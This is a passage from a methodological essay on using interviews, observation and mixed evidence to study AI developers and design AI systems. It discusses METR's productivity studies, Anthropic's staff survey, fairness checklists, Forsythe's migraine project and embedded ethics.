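Frontier-company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected serious obstacles. A former frontier researcher attributed the difference to company researchers having seen from the inside how fast progress had been. Others suggested that believers leave universities for these companies, or that the companies exaggerate to please investors. One doctoral student said that anyone in academia who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". All of these explanations could be partly true, and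 25 interviews can't show how much each contributes. Participants also said that colleagues tend to think alike, so seven frontier researchers may amount to fewer than seven independent opinions.

Some of the counts warrant caution. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use, but the results section says that half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected this. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts for the charts, and one researcher did the rest of the qualitative coding alone.

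The interviews also record opinions at one moment. A year later, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) described AI agents as already extensively used to speed up and automate parts of AI research, though it was still unclear how well self-improving systems could make frontier research more efficient.

There is less interview evidence on safety work inside these companies. One of Field and colleagues' participants was impressed that leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. That is one employee's opinion of an employer, and it doesn't describe a safety team's day-to-day work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed and interviewed experts on a related subject, the place of human research in AI safety and ethics.

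Anthropic has much better access to its own staff. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviews with 53 of them, and logs from the company's programming tool. The company recruited participants through internal channels and by approaching them directly. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work and were 50 per cent more productive as a result. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Respondents tended to hand over tasks that were boring or easy to check, and to keep decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation.

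The interviews explain individual experiences that don't show up in the averages. Some people spent more time on a task when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or persisted with something they would otherwise have given up. One person was sad to need colleagues less, and noticed that junior colleagues brought questions less often.

The sample can't show what happens at other companies, and newer models have since replaced the ones staff were using. The survey answers may also not have been fully candid, because the first question on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name. An engineer might hesitate to tell her employer that its main product slows her down, although several people evidently did say critical things.

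### Could the agreement come from asking similar people?

Leaving aside Anthropic's study of its own staff, the researchers found their participants in overlapping ways.

| Study | Main route to strangers | Own contacts | Referrals | Few or none of these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | News stories about biased products | Yes | Yes | Teams with little interest in fairness |
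| Sambasivan and colleagues | Developer communities | Yes | Yes | People on low-stakes projects |
| Hopkins and Booth | Cold e-mails | Yes | Yes | Hands-on engineers |
| Nahar and colleagues | Events and LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | Managers and clients |
| Gao and colleagues | Hugging Face profiles | Yes | Not reported | Developers of safety-critical systems |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Published datasets | Not reported | Not reported | Red-teamers at companies |
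| Dennison and colleagues | Cold e-mails | Yes | Not reported | People from failed projects |
| de Souza Santos and colleagues | Invitations within one company | Not reported | Yes | People at other companies |
| Field and colleagues | Papers and workshops | Yes | Yes | Researchers new to the subject |

Referrals can make participants within one study agree, but they are less likely to explain agreement between studies that recruited in different places. The product teams in Holstein's study had few fairness measures and tested in an ad hoc way. Years later, other researchers recruited red-teamers through published datasets. Most were doctoral students, and they also lacked common standards. Hopkins and Booth looked for people unlike Holstein's participants, and those people still talked about the diversity of data. These similarities are stronger evidence than another study of large companies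 would have been.

But findings can also agree because researchers asked similar questions. Holstein and colleagues went through the stages of building a system and asked about difficulties at each. Gao and colleagues did much the same, using a list of stages that other researchers had drawn from teams at Microsoft. People who are asked for a problem at every stage will usually think of one. Nahar and colleagues marked possible collaboration problems in 15 earlier papers before writing their interview guide, so it isn't surprising that some of the same problems came up.

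The studies also sometimes conflict, in some cases because they included different kinds of people. The developers in Dennison's study depended on domain experts, while none of the red-teamers had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. This may be because a farming service soon loses its users if its advice is wrong, whereas a published dataset can collect citations even if no chemist has checked its answers about poison gas.

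A more important disagreement is about why known problems go unsolved. Gao's developers mainly blamed a lack of guidance, whereas Sambasivan and colleagues blamed incentives, and most of Holstein's interviewees said their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness. A checklist would help developers who don't know what to do, but not those who know and lack the time to do it. Interviewees may also find it easier to say that guidance is missing than that they gave the work low priority. A researcher could test this by interviewing teams that already have detailed guidance and asking each to explain how it chose its last model, referring to the checklist as they go.

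## How far can observation and interviews be trusted?

The developers in Gao's study said they had not addressed certain risks because they lacked guidance, but nobody observed them choosing a model to see whether guidance would have made a difference. Sociologists have debated since the 1950s how far to trust such explanations without observation.

### The dispute over talk and conduct

Howard Becker and Blanche Geer, who had studied the medical students together, compared the two methods in a 1957 paper. They called participant observation "the most complete form of the sociological datum". An observer sees an event and what came before and after it, and hears participants and bystanders explain it at each stage. An interviewer usually hears one person's explanation afterwards, and may misread it because she has never heard people use the same words at work. Becker and Geer wanted interviewers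 to explain how they got from answers to conclusions, to check the conclusions by observation where possible, and otherwise to claim only what the answers directly described.

Martin Trow replied that the methods produce "different kinds of data designed to answer different kinds of questions", so the question should decide the method. A researcher should watch a meeting at the start-up to learn how it ended, but has to ask engineers at sixteen companies to learn how they think about small samples. Becker and Geer could accept this, as long as the researcher didn't also draw conclusions from the interviews about what the engineers do with small samples.

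Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, think that many interviewers do go on to say it. They call this the attitudinal fallacy, the error of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say. Their argument has three premises:

1. Sociologists mostly want to explain what people do.
2. People's accounts often differ from what they do.
3. An observer sees what people do.

An interviewer should therefore either limit her claims to what people say or show that accounts of the kind she collected predict behaviour.

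Plenty of evidence shows that people's accounts differ from their behaviour. In the 1930s Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, they were refused once. Six months later LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. The comparison is imperfect because the person who answered may not have been the person at the desk, and refusing a hypothetical guest is different from refusing a couple standing in the lobby with LaPiere. Pager and Quillian's 2005 study of employers is more careful. Employers' survey answers implied that a black applicant with a criminal record had a 61.7 per cent chance of a call back, but when such men actually applied, employers called back 14.7 per cent.

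LaPiere's hoteliers behaved better than they said they would, while the employers behaved worse, so a reader can't correct interview answers by assuming that everyone makes themselves sound better than they are. The gap between what people say and do also varies in size. Jerolmack and Khan mention that attitudes predict voting well, and that there is no simple formula for when attitudes and behavior will match.

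In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, Lamont and Swidler (2014) want to know how people classify each other, what they imagine and what lets them think well of themselves, as well as how they behave, and they reject the premise that conduct matters most. They also argue that an observer doesn't see the whole situation, because someone's duties to relatives or prison record may shape what they do without ever coming up. At an AI company, an engineer whose visa depends on his job may stay quiet in a meeting for a reason that nobody else in the room knows, and an observer would have to ask him to find out. Lamont and Swidler add that interviewers can plan comparisons, whereas an ethnographer who studied two groups of teenagers in a housing project might have written a different book if he had happened to meet two other groups.

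Jerolmack and Khan concede much of this, including that interviews reveal how people feel and help to reconstruct events that nobody can watch. The two sides still disagree about whether researchers can infer what people do from what they say. Jerolmack and Khan seem to have the stronger argument here, because Lamont and Swidler mostly answer that they are asking a different question. That answer works for a study of what "responsibility" means to engineers, but it doesn't help a study that reports what teams do with bad test results, and many interview studies of developers make claims of that sort.

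Talk and conduct are also less distinct than the dispute suggests. In *Interviews and Inference*, Tavory (2020) stresses that people's talk sets up collective action, often in ways that support the projects they describe. When the engineer tells his colleagues that a number is noise, he makes it easier to delete. An ethnography, too, is someone's account of events, and readers can seldom check it. In *Interrogating Ethnography* (2017), Steven Lubet criticised some common ethnographic practices for lack of rigour, and his essay on Social Science Space discusses a reply that Jerolmack co-wrote.

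### How wrong can developers be about their own work?

An experiment by METR provides a rare measurement of the error. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared how much time developers thought AI tools had saved them with how long their work took. (The first author is Joel Becker, not the sociologist.) Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, supplied 246 real tasks, and chance decided for each one whether they could use AI. The researchers calculated

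change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent, but the tasks had taken 19 per cent longer than similar tasks done without AI. The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent, but even at 2 per cent, their later estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

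This study is useful here because the developers had recently done the work themselves and had no obvious reason to lie, though it doesn't show how AI tools affect developers in late 2026. Its result depends on the developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task. As long as any errors in those reports were similar with and without AI, the developers could report their time well enough but were poor at estimating how much time AI had saved. That estimate required them to imagine doing the same task without AI, which none of them had done. Experts who tried to predict the result did no better. Economists expected the tasks to take 39 per cent less time, and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

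Interviewers often ask people to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, to say how much time his team saved by dropping a metric, a start-up engineer has to imagine the same project with the metric kept. The interviewer would do better to ask him when the team last calculated the metric and what he did that afternoon.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In its February report, METR (2026) estimates that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18 per cent less time (range 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (range 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150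 to $50 an hour probably put others off. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Developers told METR much of this. The timings alone suggested a small gain, and the developers' explanations showed why the real gain was probably larger. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first experiment admits to holding back tasks too, including some that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If the developers were thinking of all their work when they made their estimates, part of the 2025 gap could come from tasks that nobody timed.

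Small changes in wording also affect answers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but on three questions about the value of their work, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. Two of those three questions got different answers, although METR had designed them to get about the same one. Individual respondents were fairly consistent across questions, but they could have made the same mistake each time. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

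### What can a company's study of itself show?

Besides surveying and interviewing its staff, Anthropic analysed 200,000 records of their sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from February and August 2025.

The logs are most reliable on what the tool did. Its longest run of actions in a session without a person stepping in rose from about 10 in February to about 21 in August, while the number of messages people sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. These figures don't depend on anyone's memory, and no outsider could have collected them. The logs are less reliable on how much work staff did, because the researchers took proportional samples, which show only each task's share of use. New features rose from 14 to 37 per cent of use, but the share would have risen by the same amount if engineers had built 14 features in both months, in 100 sessions in February and 38 in August. Anthropic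 acknowledges this limit.

The productivity figures deserve more doubt. On average, staff said that AI raised their productivity by 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. They gave both figures in one sitting, so the reported rise depends on their memory of the previous year, when some of them may have had other jobs. Anthropic's form also offered six options for the size of a gain but only one for a loss, so someone who had lost half their output would tick the same box as someone who had lost a twentieth.

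Anthropic says that a 67 per cent rise in merged code changes per engineer per day roughly corroborates the survey. This support is weak because engineers can split their work into smaller changes, and because staff estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude, including nice-to-have dashboards, would not have been done without it. METR suspects that people answering such surveys count the time this extra work would have taken them without AI, which overstates AI's value to them.

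The same problem affects a larger number from 2026. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had in 2021 to 2024. A log of merged code is an exact record, but Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, since writing code is only part of the job. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa still estimates that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could do. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, which assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

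The study is most convincing where staff said things their employer would probably prefer not to hear. Some worried about losing the skills they need to check Claude's work, and one felt they were coming in "every day to put myself out of a job". People who gave their names have little reason to invent such complaints, and more reason to report high productivity. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond to the survey, from which it interviewed the first 53 respondents.

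METR would like its survey repeated inside the large AI companies and recommends asking managers or productivity specialists instead of individual staff. This would probably help, though a manager who relies on the number of merged changes would reintroduce the same error.

### What distorts observation?

People may behave differently when they know someone is taking notes. An engineer at the start-up might explain a deletion that he would normally make without comment, or move an argument with the product manager to a private chat. The usual remedy is for the observer to stay until people care more about their deadlines and colleagues than about her. She can also compare the team's records from before and after her arrival to see, for example, whether code reviews suddenly became longer. Neither remedy helps if the argument moved to a private chat in her first week and stayed there.

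The longer an observer stays, the more likely she is to adopt the team's outlook, as Gold warned. By the fourth month she may herself call a figure based on 40 essays "noise", and stop writing it down when somebody ignores such a figure. Her early notes are valuable because they record what still seemed odd to her. A colleague who has never met the team can read them and ask why those things no longer appear in her later notes, but can't ask about anything she never wrote down. An employee who studies her own company may have no such notes.

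Gatekeepers, the people who arrange access, also influence what a researcher sees, often without meaning to. If the founder introduces her to the people he trusts most, her notes will mostly record their view of the company. She can find others by checking who wrote the code, or by asking everyone she meets to name someone who would disagree with them. But she still needs the founder's permission to stay, and may put off questions he would dislike until it is too late.

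### What distorts interviews?

Interviewees often describe what they think they ought to do. In the 1950s the sociologist Dean asked factory workers how often they went to union meetings, and his own observations showed that they exaggerated. As Jerolmack and Khan recount, he concluded that the workers, largely without realising it, were answering a slightly different question, such as how often it was appropriate to go. A developer who says "we always check the results for different groups" may be doing the same. The interviewer can ask about the last time the team did this and ask to see the table of results, but the developer might choose the one release where everybody did it properly.

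Groups also differ in what they consider a good answer. Americans say they go to church about twice as often as they do, while Europeans don't overstate their attendance. Staff at one AI company might be expected to say that they use AI for everything, and staff at another that they check every line it writes. An interviewer comparing the two companies might then mistake a difference in what people like to say about themselves for a difference in how they work.

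People tend to remember events as tidier than they were. Lamont and Swidler warn that interviews encourage coherent stories, and that a life told in hindsight seems to have had a direction it lacked at the time. The same can happen with a software project. Once the start-up has published a report with two metrics, the engineer may remember a plan to simplify it. Seeing a dated copy of an earlier table could remind him that there was no plan. However, a document can also create a false memory, and it can't recover an objection that nobody wrote down.

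Interviewees sometimes withhold what they remember because their employer might find out. A safety researcher who thinks a release was premature could lose her job by saying so. Full anonymity makes it safer to talk, but it prevents the interviewer from asking follow-up questions later or comparing an answer with that person's logs. Former employees have less to lose, but some left angry and most no longer know what the team is doing.

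### The researcher's own theory

Researchers tend to notice what their theory leads them to expect. If the observer at the start-up believes that deadlines cause the team to drop awkward numbers, she will notice every number dropped before a deadline but may overlook those dropped in a quiet week. Measuring agreement with a second coder won't fix this, because two people can consistently apply the same wrong label.

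METR's survey suggests that doubts about self-reports also apply to people who study the subject professionally. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. They knew about the earlier finding that developers overestimate such gains, so their answers may have been more accurate. But they may also have overcorrected, or do work for which AI is less useful. METR leans weakly towards the view that their answers were more accurate.

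To find contrary cases, the observer could list every metric that the team stopped using in a year and compare when each was dropped with the dates of demonstrations. She still has to decide what counts as a metric and what counts as close to a deadline, so she should settle both before she looks at the dates.

### Combining sources in a Norwegian company

*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (Stray, Østvold and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies. The researchers studied a financial company with about 2,300 employees, which they call FinTech. The company had set up a temporary team of seven to build AI into its existing products. One project was a tool to interpret documents for staff who handle insurance cases. The AI team would eventually hand the tool over to a permanent product team of about ten people, who owned the software the tool had to work with. From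 October 2025 to March 2026, the researchers held 18 interviews with 15 people, spent ten days in each team's office, observed ten meetings and used internal documents.

Triangulation was most useful for understanding delays. The AI team needed the permanent team's approval for every change to its code. In meetings, the researchers repeatedly heard complaints about slow approvals, and one AI team member could not continue until an approval came. At a meeting to review their work, members wrote that working with the other team "felt a bit like a cold shoulder sometimes". In interviews, the permanent team explained that the project was not on its roadmap, and one member said that with luck they might spend ten per cent of their time on AI. Another said that the AI team had connected a component to an application that advisers used every day, and that the advisers had noticed disruptions.

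A researcher who had only watched the AI team would probably have described the permanent team as uncooperative, and one who had only interviewed the permanent team might have described the AI team as an intruder. The teams' shared code repository could also have helped, since it would normally record when someone asks for an approval and when it arrives. The paper gives no such times, so readers can't tell how long the waits were.

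The researchers got access through a member of the AI team and recognised that this might favour its version of events. So they also interviewed four people from the permanent team, as well as managers and data specialists, and checked what people said about one team against the other. The evidence still leans towards the AI team, because the researchers interviewed all seven of its members and eight of the ten meetings they observed were its own.

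Members of both teams thought that sitting apart made it harder to work together. But when the permanent team happened to move to the floor just below during the study, one of its members noticed no difference. The researchers concluded that people who depend on each other have to sit together, and being in the same building is not enough. They may well be right, but nobody tried seating the teams together, and the evidence about the move is one person's impression.

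A second contrary case concerned the researchers' theory. They began their analysis with labels from a model of effective teams. One label was redundancy, meaning that members can do each other's jobs, but the AI team's specialists mostly could not. The researchers reported the mismatch rather than stretch the label, and suggested that knowing who is good at what can take the place of redundancy. This assumes that the team was effective, and the evidence for that is largely praise from its own members and from managers, including someone who had helped set it up.

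A better test would have been whether the permanent team took over the tool and kept it running, but data collection ended before the planned handover. Stray and colleagues say that their claims concern the conditions for adoption, not its outcome, though they also list seven "success factors". Readers cannot tell from the interviews and notes whether, a few months later, the permanent team was still running the tool or had switched it off after the first fault that nobody there could fix.

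### Revisits and participants' checks

Going back later would settle what happened at FinTech. Lamont and Swidler note that interviewers rarely revisit the same people, and that an ethnographer who stays for one year doesn't learn how things turned out either. They mention Annette Lareau, who returned to families a decade after she first studied them, and recommend "punctuated ethnography". A researcher studying an AI team could learn more about adoption from three two-week visits, before, during and after a handover, than from six consecutive weeks before it. But the researcher would know the people less well and might find some of them gone, since FinTech, for example, funded its AI team for only one year at a time.

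A quicker check is to show participants the findings and ask what is wrong with them, as Dennison and colleagues did with their project summaries. This works well for facts that participants know, but badly for mistakes they all share. If METR had not timed its 16 developers' work, and had instead asked them to check a finding that AI saved them a fifth of their time, most would presumably have confirmed it.

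As in the BARD study, the information participants add is usually more useful than their approval of the findings. The developer who wrote about the first METR experiment could accept having been slower with AI some months earlier, but found it much harder to believe this of newer models. That opinion doesn't establish whether newer models slow developers down. The developer's description of which tasks to hold back was valuable, though, because METR had no record of tasks that nobody submitted.

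### When the sources disagree

Two sources that seem to conflict may describe different things. People in METR's survey who said AI made them three times as fast but only up to twice as valuable were not necessarily contradicting themselves, because AI can speed up work that has little value. For example, a researcher may build a dashboard in a tenth of the time it used to take but have little need for it.

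If the sources conflict, which one to trust depends on the fact in question. At the start-up, the repository is the best source for the date of the deletion, and the observer's notes are the best source for the order of Monday's discussion. Only the engineer can say what he was thinking on Thursday, but his account is less convincing if the notes show that he gave a different reason at the time. Colleagues who heard about the noisy number from him over lunch add little to his account.

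Some disagreements are worth keeping rather than resolving. Pager and Quillian described the difference between what employers said and what they did as a "meaningful discrepancy between two legitimate realities", and thought it deserved study in its own right. The engineer and the former teacher may both have been telling the truth about the column. If he saw no reason to restore it and she expected someone else to, their disagreement helps explain why it never came back, and a researcher who decided that only one of them was right would miss this.

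Other disagreements have to be left unresolved. The observer can't tell from the engineer's account or her notes whether he would have deleted the column if there had been no demonstration that week. She should write that she doesn't know, and watch what he does with the next noisy number when no customer is coming.

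## How can the findings inform the design of AI systems?

The essay-marking start-up could respond to the observer's findings about its missing column in four ways, and each would need different evidence to show that it worked.

| Route | What the start-up could do | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement for the system | Send an essay to a teacher whenever the system is unsure of the mark | Second-language pupils get more accurate marks than with the old version |
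| A tool for developers | Show the sample size beside every metric, and keep dropped metrics visible in grey | Teams with the new table catch more real problems than similar teams without it |
| A change to how the team works | Require a name and a review date whenever someone drops a metric | Fewer metrics vanish unnoticed, and this lasts after the researcher has left |
| A researcher who intervenes | Have the observer ask on Monday what will happen to the column | The team departs from a plan it had already written down, and similar teams without a researcher don't |

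Showing that people like a change is much easier than showing that it affects what they do. Developers may praise the new table and still ignore the grey columns, and a team may enter names and review dates for months without ever restoring a metric.

### From a workshop to a design requirement

One finding from the chatbot study suggests a design requirement. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* reports that, in the workshops on scoring criteria, experts compared the chatbot's answers with the automated judge's scores and found cases where they disagreed with the judge. They tried to fix these by clarifying the wording, adjusting the numerical scales and adding guidance. But they were editing a shared document, and nobody could rerun the judge during the session to see whether a score had changed. The paper gives this as the reason they made only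 minor edits and never restructured the criteria.

The inference from this finding to a tool has four steps:

1. Experts saw that some of the judge's scores differed from their own.
2. To correct a score, they had to predict how a language model would respond to new wording, which most of them had never done.
3. Since they could not check a prediction, small edits were the safe choice.
4. A tool that re-scores some sample conversations straight after each edit would let them try bolder changes.

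Only the first step is an observation. The second and third are interpretations, although one expert supports them by suggesting that the group "make changes live" and watch the ratings. The fourth is a prediction about a tool the team did not have.

Another possible explanation for the minor edits is that the experts were still working out what the task was. Many had never taken part in such a session, and some kept confusing the criteria with the chatbot itself. One wanted to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to relate them to their own work. If so, e-mailing the experts the criteria a week earlier would help more than re-scoring, which would give confused people one more thing to look at. Politeness may also have limited the edits, since the developers who ran the workshops had written the draft. The paper reports the confusion and the lack of time, but doesn't discuss whether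 they could explain the minor edits.

An experiment could separate the two main explanations. Researchers would randomly assign pairs of experts to four kinds of workshop, with or without immediate re-scoring, and with or without the criteria a week ahead. Someone who didn't know which workshop each document came from would count its structural changes, such as a new criterion or one split in two. If the lack of re-scoring held experts back, they should make more of these changes when they can re-score, with or without early access to the criteria. If confusion held them back, early access should account for most of the increase.

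More changes don't necessarily mean better criteria, so other experts should also rate a new set of conversations to show which criteria bring the judge's ratings closest to theirs. The conversations have to be new because experts who see live scores could keep rewording a criterion until the judge's ratings matched their own on the samples they were using.

The tool would also have to handle noise in the judge's scores. Suppose that the judge's scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale. The difference between one score before an edit and one after it then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, so a one-point rise could easily be chance. Averaging n independent scores for each version reduces this to √(2/n), or about 0.3 points when n is 20. The tool should therefore score each version repeatedly and show the average, because experts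 who saw single scores might spend the workshop reacting to noise.

Some of the paper's other recommendations rest on a value judgement as well as on evidence. It recommends that consent forms tell experts whether their contributions will be used in training, evaluation or deployment, and suggests agreements that limit the use of those contributions, for example to one organisation. The experts' worries about giving away their know-how support these recommendations only if people ought to have a say in how their know-how is used. A company could accept every observation in the study and still reject that premise. Even an experiment showing that experts contribute more under such agreements wouldn't establish that they are entitled to them.

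### Forsythe's migraine project

In the early 1990s Diana Forsythe joined a team at the University of Pittsburgh that was building a system to explain migraine to patients. Her fieldwork in expert-system laboratories had made her critical of how builders treated knowledge. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995), which Forsythe co-wrote, describes the project's first phase. The fieldworkers watched doctors and patients for 70 hours at seven sites and saw 78 neurology patients, 29 of whom had headaches. They interviewed another 12 people with migraine outside the clinic.

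The fieldwork contradicted two of the builders' assumptions, both of which neurologists had confirmed. The builders had expected patients to want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the side effects of drugs, but patients had more pressing questions. The builders had also expected patients to know little, and had planned a conventional tutoring program. But patients typically knew a great deal about migraine from experience, though their knowledge was different in kind from the doctors'.

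The patients' most urgent concern was whether their symptoms meant a brain tumour or a stroke, yet they often didn't raise this with their doctor. The team made the system address the fear for every user, whether or not they asked. This example of the first route needed both methods, because people described the fear in interviews and the observations showed how often it went unspoken in the clinic. The fieldworkers compiled 166 questions that patients had expressed in one form or another, and the builders used some of them in the system's menus.

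In her essay *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996), Forsythe argued that the system still reflected its builders' assumptions. The project was meant to empower patients, but she thought the system mostly gave them the neurologists' perspective and might reinforce the doctors' power over them.

The builders' own paper gives her some support. The system started with goals for what a patient should come to believe and broke them into smaller goals until each could become a sentence. One example in the paper is to make the patient believe that the diagnosis is migraine. For a woman called Camphor (a pseudonym), the system listed her symptoms as evidence for this diagnosis and mentioned the fear of tumours and strokes. It then told her, "Do not worry. You were diagnosed as suffering from migraine", and cited her normal physical examination. The paper also quotes a warning that this field of medicine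 is strewn with "the debris of misdiagnosis". If Camphor had suspected a mistake, the system would have given her reasons to drop the suspicion.

A frightened patient may well want reassurance, and a system that made people doubt correct diagnoses could do harm. Forsythe's criticism is therefore partly about what such a system ought to do, which fieldwork cannot settle. But she could show that the builders had taken a position on whether to let patients question the diagnosis. They could then have discussed that choice instead of treating it as settled.

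The evaluation can't show whether the fieldwork made the system better, because the builders did not compare the system with a version based on what neurologists thought patients wanted to know. They did not compare it with a printed leaflet either. Sixteen people with headaches tried the explanation program, and three of them also saw a neurologist. All 16 liked using it and 15 said it told them something new, but only nine thought the information would help them manage their headaches, and eight found something confusing or inappropriate.

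In *Designing computer-based frameworks that facilitate doctor–patient collaboration* (1998), Buchanan, Carenini and colleagues describe the system as partially implemented and tested with a small number of patients. Forsythe was not an author of this later account. The paper mentions the fieldwork in a few remarks and a footnote. According to the footnote, ethnographers determined what information patients needed and helped to design the system. They also describe finding out what patients and doctors want to know as a prerequisite for good communication tools, but the footnote does not mention examining the builders' own assumptions.

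### A checklist that developers helped to write

Checklists can fail badly when their writers don't understand the people who will use them. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists for pilots, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions. After several crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that the list was only the "outer shell" of the problem, and that an airline's procedures and culture strongly affected how pilots used it.

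Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, mention this history as a reason for involving developers from the start. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They first held 14 interviews about how people handled fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. They showed interviewees a surgical checklist but no example about fairness. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and other colleagues drafted a checklist for six stages of a system's life, from the first idea to changes after launch, with six to fourteen items at each stage.

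Nineteen people then discussed the draft in eight workshops. They attached notes to items they wanted to change and coloured dots to items that would be easy or difficult for their team. The researchers turned these comments into storyboards, such as one in which a product manager adapts the list for her team, and showed them to 21 people in 19 more workshops.

Practitioners said work on fairness was mostly ad hoc and depended on individuals who cared about it. They thought a checklist could give those individuals some backing if it fitted the team's existing workflow and the organisation supported it. At the start-up, the former teacher could have pointed to an item on the list instead of interrupting a discussion about a demonstration.

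The researchers wanted the list to start conversations more than they wanted teams to tick off its items. They modelled it on structural engineering, where a checklist can ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. The published version, the *AI Fairness Checklist*, warns that a team may miss harm to people who belong to several groups if it looks at each group separately. The start-up could have this problem with handwritten essays by second-language pupils, because its two small test sets may contain only a few of them.

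The workshops mainly showed what practitioners expected to find useful. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the checklist again with 13 practitioners from seven organisations, only three of whom had already used it. Two of those three worked on health and one on predictions for the public sector. The researchers recruited through direct e-mails, message boards about AI fairness and referrals, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many teams use the checklist.

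The study shows how much work is left once a team has a checklist. Under one item, the team must define what data it needs for testing and how much. The start-up would have to decide how many second-language essays are enough, who pays for them, and what happens if they don't arrive in time. People have to plan, negotiate and persuade to answer such questions, and the study found that colleagues and employers undervalue this work. Adapting the list may help a team agree on what it means by fairness, but it also raises the question of who owns the adapted version and is responsible for it.

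Neither study shows that a system became fairer because of the checklist. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) notes earlier research finding that people did not always use fairness tools as designers intended, partly because of organisational factors. A large company could test the checklist's effect by giving it to a random half of its teams and to the rest a year later. It could then compare which groups of people the teams tested for before release and how large the differences between those groups were.

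### Embedded ethics and socio-technical integration

Some researchers take the fourth route and join a project in order to influence it. Stuart McLennan and colleagues proposed "embedded ethics" in 2020 and developed it for medical AI in a 2022 paper. Instead of reviewing a finished system, an ethicist works with the developers from the beginning:

1. The team and the ethicist agree on what the ethicist is there to do and how closely they will work together.
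2. The ethicist attends regular meetings and learns enough about the technology to follow decisions.
3. When a decision raises an ethical problem, the ethicist analyses it and states the reasoning openly, so that developers can disagree with it.
4. They work out a response together and return to it as the system changes.

If the ethicist had joined the start-up while it was planning its test set, before anyone had a demonstration to worry about, they could have asked how many second-language essays the set needed. A reviewer who arrived at the end would have found two metrics and no sign of a third.

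The evidence that embedded ethics improves systems is thin. The first papers were mainly proposals. *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, a later article by McLennan and others, collects methods from health projects, including ethnographic observation, interviews between colleagues, workshops and analyses of bias. It shows that such collaborations can work, but the account comes from the people who took part. A comparison of similar projects with and without an embedded ethicist would be much stronger evidence.

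Erik Fisher developed a more tightly structured method, called socio-technical integration research, from fieldwork in an American nanotechnology laboratory in the 2000s. A social scientist or humanities scholar typically joins a laboratory for about twelve weeks and meets individual researchers regularly to talk through a decision they are making. They discuss four things, which at the start-up might look like this:

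- The opportunity: the team has a noisy metric and a table to prepare for Monday.
- The considerations: the metric is unreliable, the customer may ask about it, and it is the only one about these pupils.
- The alternatives: the team could keep the column, delete it, or show it with a warning about the sample.
- The outcomes: the customer may ask an awkward question, or a school may later find that the marks are unfair.

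The visitor is supposed to use conversation to help the engineer notice considerations that already affect his decisions and then use them deliberately, without telling him what to do. Fisher describes this as a move from "de facto" to "reflexive" to "deliberate" modulation.

Fisher reported changes in the first laboratory's choice of materials and its safety practices. A larger project then placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in several countries. Daan Schuurbiers, who used the approach in two laboratories, reported in 2011 that the scientists reflected on the values behind their research as well as on how to do it more effectively. These results are encouraging, but most were reported by the visiting researchers, who had an interest in seeing a change. The early studies also took place mainly in natural science and engineering laboratories, where people may have more time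 to reflect than a team preparing a product launch.

### Does intervening spoil the observation?

If the observer had asked about the column on Monday, the engineer might have kept it. The pupils might have benefited, but the observer would have lost her main finding. Once she speaks, she no longer knows what the team would have done without her, so she may give herself too much credit if it does what she suggested.

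On the other hand, an intervention can reveal things that months of watching would not. The doctoral students in the security operations centre learned how much analysts relied on screenshots by offering them a tool that didn't provide any. If the observer suggested showing the column with a warning and the product manager refused, she would learn who controls the table and what he fears from the customer. Otherwise, she might wait a year for someone else to make that suggestion.

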